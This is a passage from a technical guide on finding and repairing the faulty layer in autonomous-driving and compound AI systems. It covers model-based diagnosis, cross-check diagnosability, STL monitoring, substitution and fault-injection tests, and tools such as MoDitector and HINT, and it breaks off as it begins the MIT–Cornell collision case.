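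Two layers can be put in two orders, and each layer's average across those orders is 10 in both cases. In case A, whichever layer comes first prevents 20 collisions and the other adds nothing, so each layer's average is (20 + 0)/2. In case B, the first layer prevents none and the second then prevents 20, so the average is (0 + 20)/2.

The scores are the same in both cases, although one repair is enough in case A and useless in case B. They would also be the same if late detection alone had caused 10 collisions and late braking alone had caused the other 10. The Shapley value divides credit fairly by its own definition, but it doesn't show how the corrections interact, which a team needs to know when deciding what to repair.

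The team can measure this by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. In case A, this gives 20 − 20 − 20 = −20, so the repairs duplicate each other. In case B, it gives 20 − 0 − 0 = 20, so each repair depends on the other. If each delay had caused its own 10 collisions, the result would be 20 − 10 − 10 = 0, and the team could treat the repairs separately.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional layer. Four layers have 16 combinations, including the one with no corrections, so the full table takes 1,600 runs at 100 runs each. Correcting only one layer at a time would save time, but in case B it would wrongly suggest that neither layer mattered.

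The tester may be able to distinguish the cases without reruns by checking the 80 runs that had no collision. If detection is late in one of these runs but the brake command is on time, late detection is not always enough to cause a collision, which rules out case B. The tester should compare delays of similar length, since a short delay may be harmless even if a longer one causes a collision. If neither delay occurs without the other, the traces can't distinguish the cases, and the tester has to rerun the scenario with corrected outputs.

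### Derive the possible faults from contradictions

Testers can list possible faults systematically instead of relying on what occurs to them. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave a method that needs a description of how each component behaves when it works and observations of what the system did. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component worked, at least one component must be faulty.

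Reiter defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components for which the following statements are consistent:

1. The description of the system is true.
2. The observations are true.
3. Every component outside the set worked correctly.

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. Without that requirement, "everything is broken" would explain almost any failure.

To find diagnoses, the tester first looks for conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all have worked correctly, given the observations. For example, suppose a car is changing lanes on a test track when a dummy pedestrian moves into its path. The perceptual layer (P) should report the pedestrian in its object list. Given that report, the planning layer (L) should produce a trajectory that stops the car, and the executive layer (X) should independently break off the lane change. The trace contains the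 trajectory and the executive's commands, but not the object list. The trajectory did not stop the car, and the executive let the lane change continue.

If P and L had both worked, the trajectory would have stopped the car. It did not, so {P, L} is a conflict set. If P and X had both worked, the executive would have broken off the lane change, so {P, X} is a conflict set too.

A diagnosis has to include at least one member of every conflict set, because each set contains at least one faulty component. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, which are the smallest sets that share a member with every conflict set. Here the tester can find them in two steps:

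1. P belongs to both {P, X} and {P, L}, so {P} is a diagnosis.
2. If P worked, X must be faulty to account for {P, X}, and L must be faulty to account for {P, L}. So {L, X} is the other diagnosis.

The set {P, L} also shares a member with both conflict sets, but it is not minimal because P is enough.

Reiter considered single-fault diagnoses more likely because components normally fail independently. If each layer independently had a 1% chance of being faulty, a fault in P alone would be about 99 times as likely as faults in both L and X. But L and X could both be late because they share an overloaded processor, for example, so the tester should check for common causes before dismissing the double fault.

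With the missing object list, the tester could tell which of the two diagnoses is correct. If the tester repeats the run, sees the same behaviour and finds the pedestrian on the list in time, L and X are both faulty. If the pedestrian is not on the list, P is faulty, but the run doesn't show whether L and X are also faulty, because neither received a report of a pedestrian.

### A measurement can lengthen the list

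Another of Reiter's examples shows how masking produces explanations that a tester might overlook. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each receive 3 and 2, so each should output 6. One adder, A1, adds the results of M1 and M2, and another, A2, adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should therefore output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

The obvious diagnoses are M1 and A1, since either could cause the wrong answer alone. Two pairs of faults, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}, could also explain it, because a correct output from A2 does not prove that M2 worked. M2 could have output 4, which would explain the 10, while M3 output 8 and restored A2's result to 12. Or M3 could have worked, and an error in A2 could have happened to cancel M2's.

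Suppose the tester now measures M2's output. If it is 6, only {M1} and {A1} remain. If it is 4, only the two double faults remain. If it is 5, the measurement rules out all four original diagnoses, and four triple faults, such as {M1, M2, M3}, replace them. So when a measurement contradicts every diagnosis on the list, more components may be faulty than the tester had supposed.

Reiter also gave an algorithm for computing the diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that it could miss some diagnoses and published a corrected version, which is the better starting point for an implementation.

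The method is hard to apply to AI systems mainly because it needs a description of correct behaviour. An engineer can describe exactly what a multiplier or a braking rule should do, but usually can't do this for a neural network that detects pedestrians. The tester can use a weaker description, such as "reports any adult within 40 metres in daylight", but the diagnoses will then be only as good as that description. The method also considers only the components on the tester's list, so it would miss a faulty cable between two computers if nobody had listed the cable.

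### How many faults can cross-checks identify?

Reiter's method assumes that the observations are true. But in many systems the components check one another, and a faulty component may give a wrong verdict. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out how many faults such checks can identify. In their model, a healthy component always judges another correctly, while a faulty component's verdict may be right or wrong.

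Suppose that a system has *n* units, of which at most *t* are faulty. Preparata and colleagues proved that one round of tests can identify every faulty unit only if two conditions hold:

- *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1, so that the healthy units are always in the majority.
- At least *t* other units test each unit.

If half the units were faulty, they could pass one another and fail all the healthy ones. The healthy units would pass one another and fail the faulty ones, so nobody could tell which half was faulty. The other condition matters because, if fewer than *t* units test a unit, all its testers could be faulty, and nobody could learn anything about it from their verdicts.

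These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that they are sufficient if no two units test each other. If some do, then for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* units must also together test more than *p* units outside the group.

Suppose five units form a ring in which each unit tests the next, and unit 5 tests unit 1. Each unit has only one tester, so the results can identify one faulty unit but not always two. For example, if unit 1 fails unit 5's test and every other test passes, unit 1 may be the only faulty unit, or units 1 and 2 may both be faulty, with unit 1 wrongly passing unit 2.

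The ring is still useful, because unit 1 is faulty in both explanations. Engineers can repair it and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis, and showed that the ring always allows it when at most two units are faulty. Identifying both faulty units in one round would take ten tests instead of five, because each unit would have to test the next two units in the ring instead of one.

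By this standard, the four layers of a decision system could identify at most one faulty layer by testing each other, since identifying two would require five layers. Most systems probably can't identify even one, because a planning layer typically uses the perceptual layer's output without testing it. Cross-checks are more practical within the perceptual layer, where several modules often estimate the same thing.

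### Cross-checks in a car's perception

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies these limits to vehicles. In its example, a car's position is estimated separately by satellite positioning and by comparing lidar data with a map, and its movement is estimated separately from cameras and from motion sensors. Software can compare estimates of the same quantity and report a disagreement.

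A disagreement between two estimates does not show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives the example of a test that compares the number of obstacles detected by lidar and by camera. If the numbers differ, at least one detector has missed an obstacle or reported one that isn't there. The test still passes if both detectors miss the same obstacle.

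More comparisons can narrow the possibilities. Suppose that a fusion module combines the lidar and camera detections, and the software compares the camera's obstacles with the lidar's and also with the fused list. If both comparisons fail, five combinations of faults could be responsible:

- the camera detector alone
- the camera and lidar detectors
- the camera detector and the fusion module
- the lidar detector and the fusion module
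- all three

If the tester can assume that only one module is faulty, it must be the camera detector. Without that assumption, the two comparisons are also consistent with a working camera detector and two other faulty modules.

In their 2022 paper, Antonante and colleagues tested this approach on the obstacle detection in Apollo 7.0. They used ten kinds of simulated scenario, which included a pair of turkeys on the road and a pedestrian hidden by a truck. The system had lidar, camera and radar detectors and a fusion module. The researchers compared every pair of outputs on the number, positions and types of obstacles, which made 18 tests. The simulator supplied the ground truth about the obstacles.

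A statistical method that combined the test results identified faults in the modules' outputs with 96.7% accuracy, but faults in the modules themselves with only 83.0%. The researchers expected this gap because the tests check outputs directly and modules only indirectly. A much simpler rule, which attributed each disagreement to the module ranked in advance as less reliable, reached 85.6% for modules. The researchers warn that the simple rules they used for comparison tended to report too many faults.

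The 83.0% also overstates how well the method finds the origin of a problem. The researchers labelled a module as faulty whenever its output was wrong. If the camera missed a pedestrian and the fused list therefore omitted that person, they would also label the fusion module as faulty. The method therefore located errors, which may appear in a later module than the fault that caused them.

### People stand in for better components

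Developers can also learn how a component affects the whole system by correcting its output and seeing what changes. This is hard when nobody has built a better component, so Nushi, Kamar and colleagues had people do the component's work (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2016).

Researchers studied a system that writes captions for photographs in three steps. A visual detector lists words that match the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000. An older kind of statistical language model turns these words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks the best one.

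The researchers took 1,000 images and paid people online to rate the captions. In other tasks, people corrected each component's output, for instance by removing an object that was not in the photograph, deleting captions that made no sense, or choosing the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining steps, and had people rate the new captions. The full procedure cost $1,850.

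| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker, but improvements to the reranker helped more. This does not prove that the reranker caused most of the bad captions. The reranker comes last, so a person doing its job can avoid a bad caption whichever component produced it. The result therefore shows how much a perfect reranker could achieve. Even that would not fix every caption, because for 19.2% of the images most people found no suitable caption in the top ten.

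Some corrections made captions worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the computer from the list, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Across all the images, correcting only the activities in the detector's list, such as "holding", lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

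That drop is seven images in 1,000, which could easily be noise in the ratings. The individual cases are better evidence because the researchers could follow each step. They also found that they sometimes could not divide the blame among the components. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had given "blender" a low score, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence anyway.

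### Does a better part make a better system?

Later research also found that improving one part can make the whole system worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that this can happen even if engineers retrain the downstream models to suit the improved one. They found examples in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images.

They also explained how it happens. An image model might get better at distinguishing cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way, which would leave a later model less able to tell breeds apart. An improved output can also follow a more complicated pattern that a later model is too simple to use or needs more training data to learn. And if two models feed a third, improving one may make it so similar to the other that the third loses information it used to get from their differences.

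A more common result in driving research is that improving one component makes little difference. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a substantial gap between how accurately a module predicted other road users' movements and how well the car drove. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave several planners perfect predictions in simulation, but none of them drove significantly better. The planners may have been unable to use better predictions, much as the captioning system's language model could not use a corrected list, so this result doesn't show that prediction is unimportant.

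A component's importance can also change as engineers work on the others. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) reports that as the team added rules to its planner, driving performance came to depend more on accurate perception, and a perception error could stop the car. After such a change, earlier findings about which component causes failures may be out of date.

Testers also cannot assume that separate gains add up. They nearly did in the captioning study, where the three separate improvements totaled 27.5 percentage points and the joint improvement was 29.1. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a large shortfall for systems that search for documents before a language model writes an answer. Based on the sum of the separate gains, a measure of search quality should have risen from 0.412 to 0.667, but the combined system achieved only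 28% of that rise. According to the paper, the versions compared did not match exactly, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

Some researchers still assume that better parts make better systems, as *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) does to make its mathematical analysis possible. The assumption may be reasonable for choosing among models, but the captioning and detection results are reasons to check it before relying on it in a diagnosis.

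### Combined causes still need repairs

Some failures have no single responsible layer, so it can be a mistake to look for one. In case A, each collision needed two delays, so calling either of them "the" cause would be arbitrary. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* attributes several failed Apollo runs to both late detection and the poor choice that followed. In these runs, the car detected a pedestrian only at close range, slowed down in time, and then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, so it never reached its destination.

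The cause may also lie between components or outside the software. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components and identified 23 kinds of failure, classified by the boundaries where components interact. It concludes that such systems fail in ways that their individual components do not. US investigators found that an "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to Uber's fatal collision in 2018.

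Someone still has to change something specific to fix a failure. Antonante and colleagues give three reasons to identify the faulty component: different faults call for different responses while the car is driving, designers need to know where to direct their work, and regulators may need to establish responsibility after an accident. Even failures at the boundaries between components can be repaired at a specific place. *Compound AI System Reliability* recommends measures such as checking the quality of one component's output before another uses it, and cutting off a component that keeps failing. In controlled tests with deliberately introduced faults, a combination of such measures reduced the average recovery time by 71%.

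Both arguments are sound, because the objection is about what caused the failure and the reply is about where to intervene. The cause can be a combination of layers, a boundary or a management decision, and the best place to intervene need not be where the failure began. A team that confuses the two questions may repair the layer that is easiest to fix and then record it as the cause, which would mislead whoever investigates the next failure.

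In case A, for instance, the team could prevent all 20 collisions by repairing only the brake command. The late detections would continue, and on a wet road, where the car needs more distance to stop, a late detection might cause a collision even with the brake command repaired. The team should therefore keep the perceptual fault on its list after the car passes the scenario, and test it again with less room to stop.

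## Isolate the layer at fault

After listing the faults that could explain a failure, a tester has to find out which of them caused it. The tester first records a synchronised trace, then finds when the behaviour first broke its specification, reproduces the failure, compares each layer's output with what that layer's input warranted, intervenes on the suspected layer, repairs the fault, and retests.

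### Fifteen papers on debugging

Researchers have published much more on making driving systems fail than on debugging the failures. Shaw and colleagues searched for papers from January 2015 to February 2025 on debugging these systems, screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 results, and kept 15. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* cites a survey that found more than 30 papers on testing in leading venues alone over four years. The gap is clear, but the ratio means little because the two counts followed different rules.

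Two of the 15 papers catalogue bugs and offer no debugging method. In one, Shaw and colleagues report that failures concentrate in the planning module, that wrong configurations and badly implemented algorithms cause a large share of faults, and that a repair changes 104 lines of code on average. Planning is therefore a reasonable place to look first when a tester knows nothing else. However, the catalogue draws on bugs that developers reported and fixed in code, so it may miss faults that come from a badly trained network.

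### Record a synchronised trace

The trace should contain every message that passes between layers, with the times when one layer sent it and the next layer read it. This is a lot of data, because most Apollo modules run at least ten times a second. Each produces 600 to 1,200 outputs in a test of one or two minutes, and a single planning message can hold over a thousand numbers.

If the clocks are out of sync, effects can appear to come before their causes. Gaps in the trace are harder to notice. An executive layer that suppresses a braking request may send nothing, and the trace looks the same as if braking had never been requested. Testers should make the executive log the requests it suppresses as well as those it passes on.

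Messages also contain little information about a layer's memory, such as the path it last chose. In *Debugging Autonomous Driving Systems Using Serialized Software Components*, Minnerup, Lenz and colleagues (2016) therefore saved the complete internal state of a trajectory planner before each cycle. For seven minutes of simulated parking, the saved states took up 10 MB, compared with 812 MB for a recording of the planner's inputs. Each save took less than a millisecond.

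### Find when the behaviour broke its specification

A collision is easy to see, but the run had usually gone wrong some time before it. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, and a program called a monitor can check a trace against such rules. This one requires the car to keep a safe distance throughout a run:

G (*d*(*t*) ≥ *c*)

G means "at every moment", *d*(*t*) is the distance at time *t* between the outlines of the car and the nearest object, and *c* is the smallest distance allowed. The monitor also calculates a numerical margin, called robustness:

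*ρ* = min (*d*(*t*) − *c*)

Suppose *c* is 2 metres and the trace contains these distances:

| Time | Distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 4.5 m | +2.5 m |
| 7 s | 2.6 m | +0.6 m |
| 8 s | 1.4 m | −0.6 m |
| 9 s | 0.5 m | −1.5 m |
| 10 s | 2.3 m | +0.3 m |

The run's robustness is its worst margin, −1.5 metres. The violation interval, when the margin is negative, lasts from 8 to 9 seconds. The car never hit anything, so a test for collisions alone would have passed the run. Robustness is also useful for runs that pass, because a worst margin of 0.1 metres is a warning, unlike one of 3 metres.

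A badly chosen *c* produces violations in runs that any driver would call normal, such as passing parked cars in a narrow street. Sparse sampling can hide violations. If the trace had skipped from 7 to 10 seconds, every margin in it would have been positive.

The violation interval shows when the behaviour became wrong, which is later than the fault and sometimes much later. If a rule requires the car to pass an obstacle within 30 seconds, the monitor can't report a violation until the 30 seconds are up, even if the car made the wrong decision in the first second. The tester therefore has to search backwards from the interval to find the fault.

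### Reproduce the failure from a saved state

Running the scenario again may not reproduce the failure, since the modules' timing varies from run to run. Replaying the recorded inputs to a layer works better, but the layer's internal state can still drift from what it was in the car. Loading a saved state avoids the drift because the tester reruns only the cycle that went wrong.

Minnerup and colleagues describe a case from a project with the carmaker Audi, in which a separate team noticed that a test car was driving less smoothly than usual:

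1. The developers looked through the recorded accelerations and found a moment at which the planned and measured values should have nearly met but did not.
2. The planner's log messages confirmed that it had started from a wrong value for the car's current acceleration.
3. They loaded the state saved just before that cycle. The planner's display of the car's position and path showed nothing unusual.
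4. They stepped through the cycle line by line and reached a function that interpolates between two values. Its result should have been between them, and was not.
5. They corrected the function, ran the same saved state again and saw the right value. They also added a test for that function.

A difference of a few milliseconds made this problem disappear, so replaying the inputs could easily have failed to reproduce it. In other cases, the saved state helped show that the planner had worked correctly.

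The method can fail if the code that saves the state leaves something out. The reloaded planner then behaves differently from the original, and the tester may mistake the difference for the fault. To check for this, Minnerup and colleagues suggest comparing the system's behaviour with and without saving and reloading.

### Shrink the scenario

Delta debugging shrinks a failing test by removing parts that aren't needed to reproduce the failure. If a scenario has eight other vehicles, the tester removes one and reruns it. The tester leaves that vehicle out if the car still fails and puts it back if the failure disappears, then repeats this with the next vehicle. After eight reruns, perhaps two vehicles remain, and the tester has far less to examine in the trace.

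If the failure is intermittent, one clean run after a removal is weak evidence that the removal prevented it, so the tester has to repeat each step. Shaw and colleagues also warn that removing one vehicle can change when another meets the car under test. Suppose a van delays a cyclist so that the cyclist reaches a junction at the same time as the car. Without the van, the cyclist is gone before the car arrives and the failure disappears, although the car's software may never have reacted to the van. The tester can check for this by removing the van but making the cyclist keep to the recorded times.

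Shrinking a failing scenario leaves the trigger, which is something in the scene, but the fault is in the system. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tesla that braked hard because its software recognised a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. Delta debugging would identify the billboard as the trigger. Removing it would prevent the braking, but the fault would still be in the software, probably in the perceptual layer or in whatever should have checked the sign against a map.

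### Judge each layer by its own input

There are several reasons not to read the trace from the start and blame the first layer that does something odd.

Odd behaviour may be harmless. In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues trained a detector on normal runs of two simulated robots. The detector then flagged runs whose low-level activity, such as memory use, looked different. Depending on the robot and the monitoring tool, up to half of the flagged runs broke none of the researchers' safety rules. On the commercial robot, the detector also missed at least half of the runs that did break a rule.

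A real error may also be irrelevant to the failure under investigation. If the perceptual layer misses a parked car 80 metres away at the start of a run but detects it correctly from 60 metres, the miss comes first in the trace but probably did not contribute to a collision at the next junction. A layer may also behave oddly because it is compensating for another layer, as when a controller steers sharply to follow a path that the planner has suddenly moved.

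The fairer method is still to compare each layer's output with the input it received.

### How MoDitector divides the blame

*MoDitector* turns this comparison into formulas for four modules:

| Module | What it put out | What the tool compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detected objects | True objects in the simulator |
| Prediction | Forecast paths | True paths, shifted by the perception error |
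| Planning | Planned path | Forecast paths of the detected objects |
| Control | The car's next position and speed | The planned position and speed |

The prediction check is the least obvious. Suppose the perceptual layer places another car 1 metre too far to the left. Even a perfect forecast from that starting point will be 1 metre off. The tool therefore adds the error to every point of the true path:

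*p̄*(*t* + *k*) = *p*(*t* + *k*) + Δ*p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t* + *k*) is the other car's true position *k* steps later, Δ*p*(*t*) is the perception error at the moment of the forecast, and *p̄* is the path the tool compares the forecast with. If perception places the car 1 metre too far left, a forecast that runs parallel to the true path, 1 metre to its left, has a prediction error of zero. If the car cuts in and the forecast keeps it in its lane, the tool attributes only the error from missing the cut-in to the prediction module.

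The formula assumes that the perception error stays constant over the forecast, which the paper describes as reasonable for half a second to a second. This assumption seems less safe when the error is growing. If the detected position of a stationary car slides by 0.1 metres every tenth of a second, the car appears to move at 1 metre per second. A sensible forecast puts it half a metre farther on after half a second, and MoDitector attributes that half metre to prediction, although the perceptual layer caused it.

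MoDitector attributes a collision to a module only if that module alone exceeded its error limit in the half second before it. When the researchers ran two existing test generators, 237 of the 363 resulting collisions did not meet this condition. MoDitector searches for collisions that do by varying the weather and the other vehicles' speeds and routes. It keeps scenarios in which the target module's error is large, the other modules' errors are small and the car comes close to hitting something.

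The researchers tested it on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in four motorway and junction scenarios. They compared it with random generation and the same two generators, and gave every method three hours per run. Then they reran each collision with the blamed module's output corrected:

| Module blamed | Collisions found by MoDitector | Best result of the other methods | MoDitector's collisions that correction prevented |
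|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

The counts are averages over three repetitions. In total, MoDitector found 216.7 such collisions, against 79.0 for the best of the other methods. MoDitector had an advantage because the other methods did not search for failures with a single cause.

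The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. No simulator can supply the ideal plan, so the researchers "corrected" planning and control by making the car brake immediately, which can prevent a collision whichever module caused it. The correction also started at most half a second before impact. In half a second, braking at 8 m/s² leaves a car only a metre short of where it would otherwise have been, so it is surprising that this was always enough. The scores for perception and prediction are more convincing because the researchers supplied true positions and paths and left the planner to respond.

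### Substitute a correct output

MoDitector's reruns are substitution tests, in which the tester replaces one layer's output with a correct one and sees whether the failure disappears. The tool in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* builds its whole diagnosis on them. A simulator already holds the true positions and future paths of other road users, and it can move the car exactly along the planned path as if control were perfect. That gives ideal stand-ins for every module except planning, which the tool handles by elimination:

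1. Replace all the other modules at once. If the failure remains, the planner is responsible, because it is the only real module left.
2. If the failure disappears, restore the modules and replace them one at a time. The module whose replacement prevents the failure is responsible.
3. Find the decisive moment by halving the run. Correct the module from the midpoint onwards. If that prevents the failure, try a later start, and if not, an earlier one. The search ends at the last output whose correction would still have been in time.

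For a module with 600 outputs, the halving takes about ten reruns. The tool can't match outputs one to one between runs because the modules never run at exactly the same moments twice. Instead, it groups outputs from times when the car had a similar position, speed and acceleration. The researchers report that it identified the right module for every real Apollo bug they tried and the right output in over 98% of cases overall, within 20 minutes.

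Elimination can wrongly attribute a planner's fault to the perceptual layer. Real detections jitter by a few centimetres, and a planner should tolerate that. If it swerves whenever an obstacle appears to move slightly, substituting perfect positions in step 1 will remove the failure, and step 2 will then attribute the failure to perception even though the noise was normal. A tester can check for this by using substitute positions that have a normal amount of jitter. The tool also assumes that only one module is responsible, so step 2 finds nothing if two faults are each enough to cause the collision.

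### When a replay stops being valid

Testers can also make substitutions in a recorded drive, without a simulator, but this works only until the corrected system acts differently from the original.

Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 metres per second and its detector missed a pedestrian. The tester replays the recording with a repaired detector, and the planner now orders braking at 6 m/s². The braking car would be 3 metres behind the recorded one after one second and 12 metres behind after two. The images still come from the car that did not brake, so the pedestrian looks closer than they would be and keeps getting closer as though the brakes did not work. The planner may respond with an emergency stop that would have been unnecessary had the images reflected its braking.

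The replay is reliable only up to the moment of braking, so it is good evidence that the repaired system would have started to brake, but it can't show that the car would have stopped in time. To find where the replay stops being reliable, the tester can calculate the car's position from the new commands and compare it with the recorded position. Once the difference is large enough to affect the layer under test, the test has to continue in a closed loop.

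A simulator solves this for the car but not always for other road users. If the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, it will drive into a car that now brakes, and the repair will seem to have caused a new collision. MoDitector used recorded paths as its "correct" predictions, which works only if the other vehicles keep to their set routes whatever the car does.

### Inject the suspected fault

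In fault injection, the tester takes a run that passes, introduces the suspected fault and checks whether the same failure appears. If it does, the fault is enough to cause the failure in those conditions, though something else may have caused it in the original run. A substitution test on the original run can show whether the suspected fault was the cause there.

The size of the injected error matters a great deal. In *MoDitector*, the researchers took 100 normal runs and added random errors to one module at a time. These are the average shares of runs that then failed:

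| Module | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (size or position of detected objects) | 3% at 10% | 6% at 20% | 19% at 50% |
| Prediction (points on forecast paths) | 1% at 0.1 m | 17% at 0.5 m | 45% at 1 m |
| Planning (points on the planned path) | 3% at 0.1 m | 15% at 0.2 m | 31% at 0.5 m |

Most of these runs succeeded even with the large errors, so finding an error in a trace is weak evidence that it caused the failure. But random errors partly cancel out from one moment to the next, while a real fault often produces errors in the same direction every time. A tester who suspects that a detector always places pedestrians too far away should inject that bias instead of random errors.

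### From a failed overtake to one condition

Knowing the layer still leaves the tester with a lot of code. The Apollo bug mentioned earlier, in which the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to pass, shows how the search can narrow. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the faulty code and its repair, and a tester could get there like this:

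1. The symptom is an unfinished task. There was no collision and no error message.
2. The planner's output was a path that stayed behind the vehicle. Its input included a forecast that the vehicle would move into the way, so following was a reasonable response.
3. The prediction module's input showed a vehicle that was barely moving. Nothing in it warranted that forecast, so prediction becomes the suspect. Giving the planner the vehicle's true path should confirm this, if the car then overtakes.
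4. Within the prediction module, a function called FilterLaneSequences discards some of the paths that a nearby vehicle might take. Its purpose is to assume that vehicles close to the car will stay in their lanes, so that the car does not become too cautious.
5. The function discarded a possible path whenever a distance to the car was below a set limit. It never checked whether that path involved a lane change, so it also removed valid paths with high confidence scores. Later steps had to choose from what was left and picked a wrong one.

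Apollo's developers merged the repair in October 2017. It added a second condition, so the function now discards a path only if the distance is below the limit *and* the path is a change to the left or right lane. The original rule was meant to make the car less cautious but made it more cautious, and the code ran without errors both before and after the repair.

### HINT searches from the trace to the code

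The same paper presents HINT, a tool that uses language models to automate this kind of search. It works from a single failed run, without rerunning the scenario.

HINT first looks for the responsible module. It aligns the modules' outputs in time, finds the violation interval with STL monitors, and plots a top-down view of the traffic on a map. A language model uses this to describe the scene in writing and propose hypotheses, such as "prediction gave a wrong path for the vehicle ahead". For each hypothesis, HINT runs a suitable check on the trace. It tests whether the module's output follows from its input, explains what the later modules did, and is plausible given the map and obstacles. The model then judges whether the anomaly is the source of the failure, a result of another module's error, a compensating response or a coincidence, and drops or refines the hypothesis.

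HINT then searches that module's code. It works out which tasks, such as filtering paths, would have run in this scenario and ignores the rest. For each task, one agent reads only the design documents and describes what the task should do, while another reads only the code and describes what it does. Keeping them apart stops the code from colouring the account of what the designers intended. Both descriptions cover the task's goal, the conditions that activate it, its safety constraints and its assumptions, and HINT scores how far they disagree:

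*S* = *p*₀ + (*V* − *p*₀) · *R*₁ · *R*₂

*V* is the worst disagreement, from 0 to 1, with safety weighted most heavily. *R*₁ is the reliability of the design evidence, *R*₂ is the share of the relevant code that HINT could read, and *p*₀ is 1 divided by the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, a disagreement of 0.8, and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.59. If the documents were so vague that *R*₁ was only 0.3, the score would be 0.23, below HINT's cut-off of 0.3, and HINT would drop the task. Dropping such tasks prevents false alarms from poor documentation but could also hide a real fault.

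The researchers tested HINT on 72 faults in Apollo 9.0, 63 that they had injected and nine from the project's history. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. It did better than both ACAV, a tool that traces causes in recordings of accidents, and MoDitector-style module checks, which tended to flag modules for errors passed on from other modules.

For the code, the main measure is Class@5. A class is a unit of source code that groups related functions, and Class@5 is the share of bugs for which the faulty class is among the tool's first five suggestions. Function@10 does the same for single functions and the first ten suggestions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the main baseline, and AutoFL and LocAgent are research tools that find bugs with language models:

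| Tool | Told the faulty module? | Class@5, injected | Class@5, real | Function@10, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | No | 66.7% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | No | 28.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Code with HINT's checks | No | 55.6% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| HINT | Yes | 74.6% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 66.7% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| LocAgent | Yes | 17.5% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| AutoFL | Yes | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

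HINT's 77.8% is seven bugs out of nine. For those seven, a developer would have found the faulty class by reading at most five classes, which is far less code than a module with tens of thousands of lines, but would still have had to find the bug itself. HINT's first suggestion was right much less often, at 44.4% in one of the paper's tables and 22.2% in another.

Nine real bugs are also a very small sample. Seven successes out of nine are consistent with a true rate of about 40% to 97%, and HINT succeeded on only two more bugs than Claude Code. The injected faults are better evidence that HINT leads, although Claude Code did better on them with its first suggestion when both tools were told the module (57.2% against 46.0%). Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a stronger model might change the comparison.

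The benchmark has no perception faults, and each failure followed within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible. Because HINT never reruns anything, its answer is a well-supported hypothesis, and a substitution test is still worth doing before anyone changes the code.

### Retest the repaired system

The first retest should use the saved state or recorded input that produced the failure, because this is quick and a pass is unlikely to be due to chance. Minnerup and colleagues' method lets developers load a state saved by an old version of the planner into a repaired one. If the wrong value is still there, the repair missed the fault.

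The next step is to rerun the whole scenario in a closed loop, with enough repetitions to catch the failure if it was intermittent. It helps to compare the STL margins from before and after the repair. If the worst margin has risen from −1.5 metres to only +0.1, the car passes, but the main fault may remain.

Then the tester has to look for new failures. In the overtaking example, the obvious risk is that the car now drives too aggressively, so the tests should include a nearby vehicle that actually changes lanes. Repairs to a neural network need a wider search. Shaw and colleagues point out that changing a network's weights to correct its answer to one input can alter its answers to others, which may make the system fail a scenario it used to pass.

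## Follow two collisions through the layers

How much investigators can learn from a collision in a live trial depends on what the cars recorded and who can read it. In 2007, two driverless cars hit each other at low speed, and the teams that built them compared their logs. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators published what its software had calculated in the last few seconds before the impact.

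### Two driverless cars at a junction

MIT's Talos, a Land Rover, and Cornell's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, competed in the Urban Challenge, the race that Boss won. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), who came from both teams, reconstructed the two cars' collision from both cars' logs in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*.

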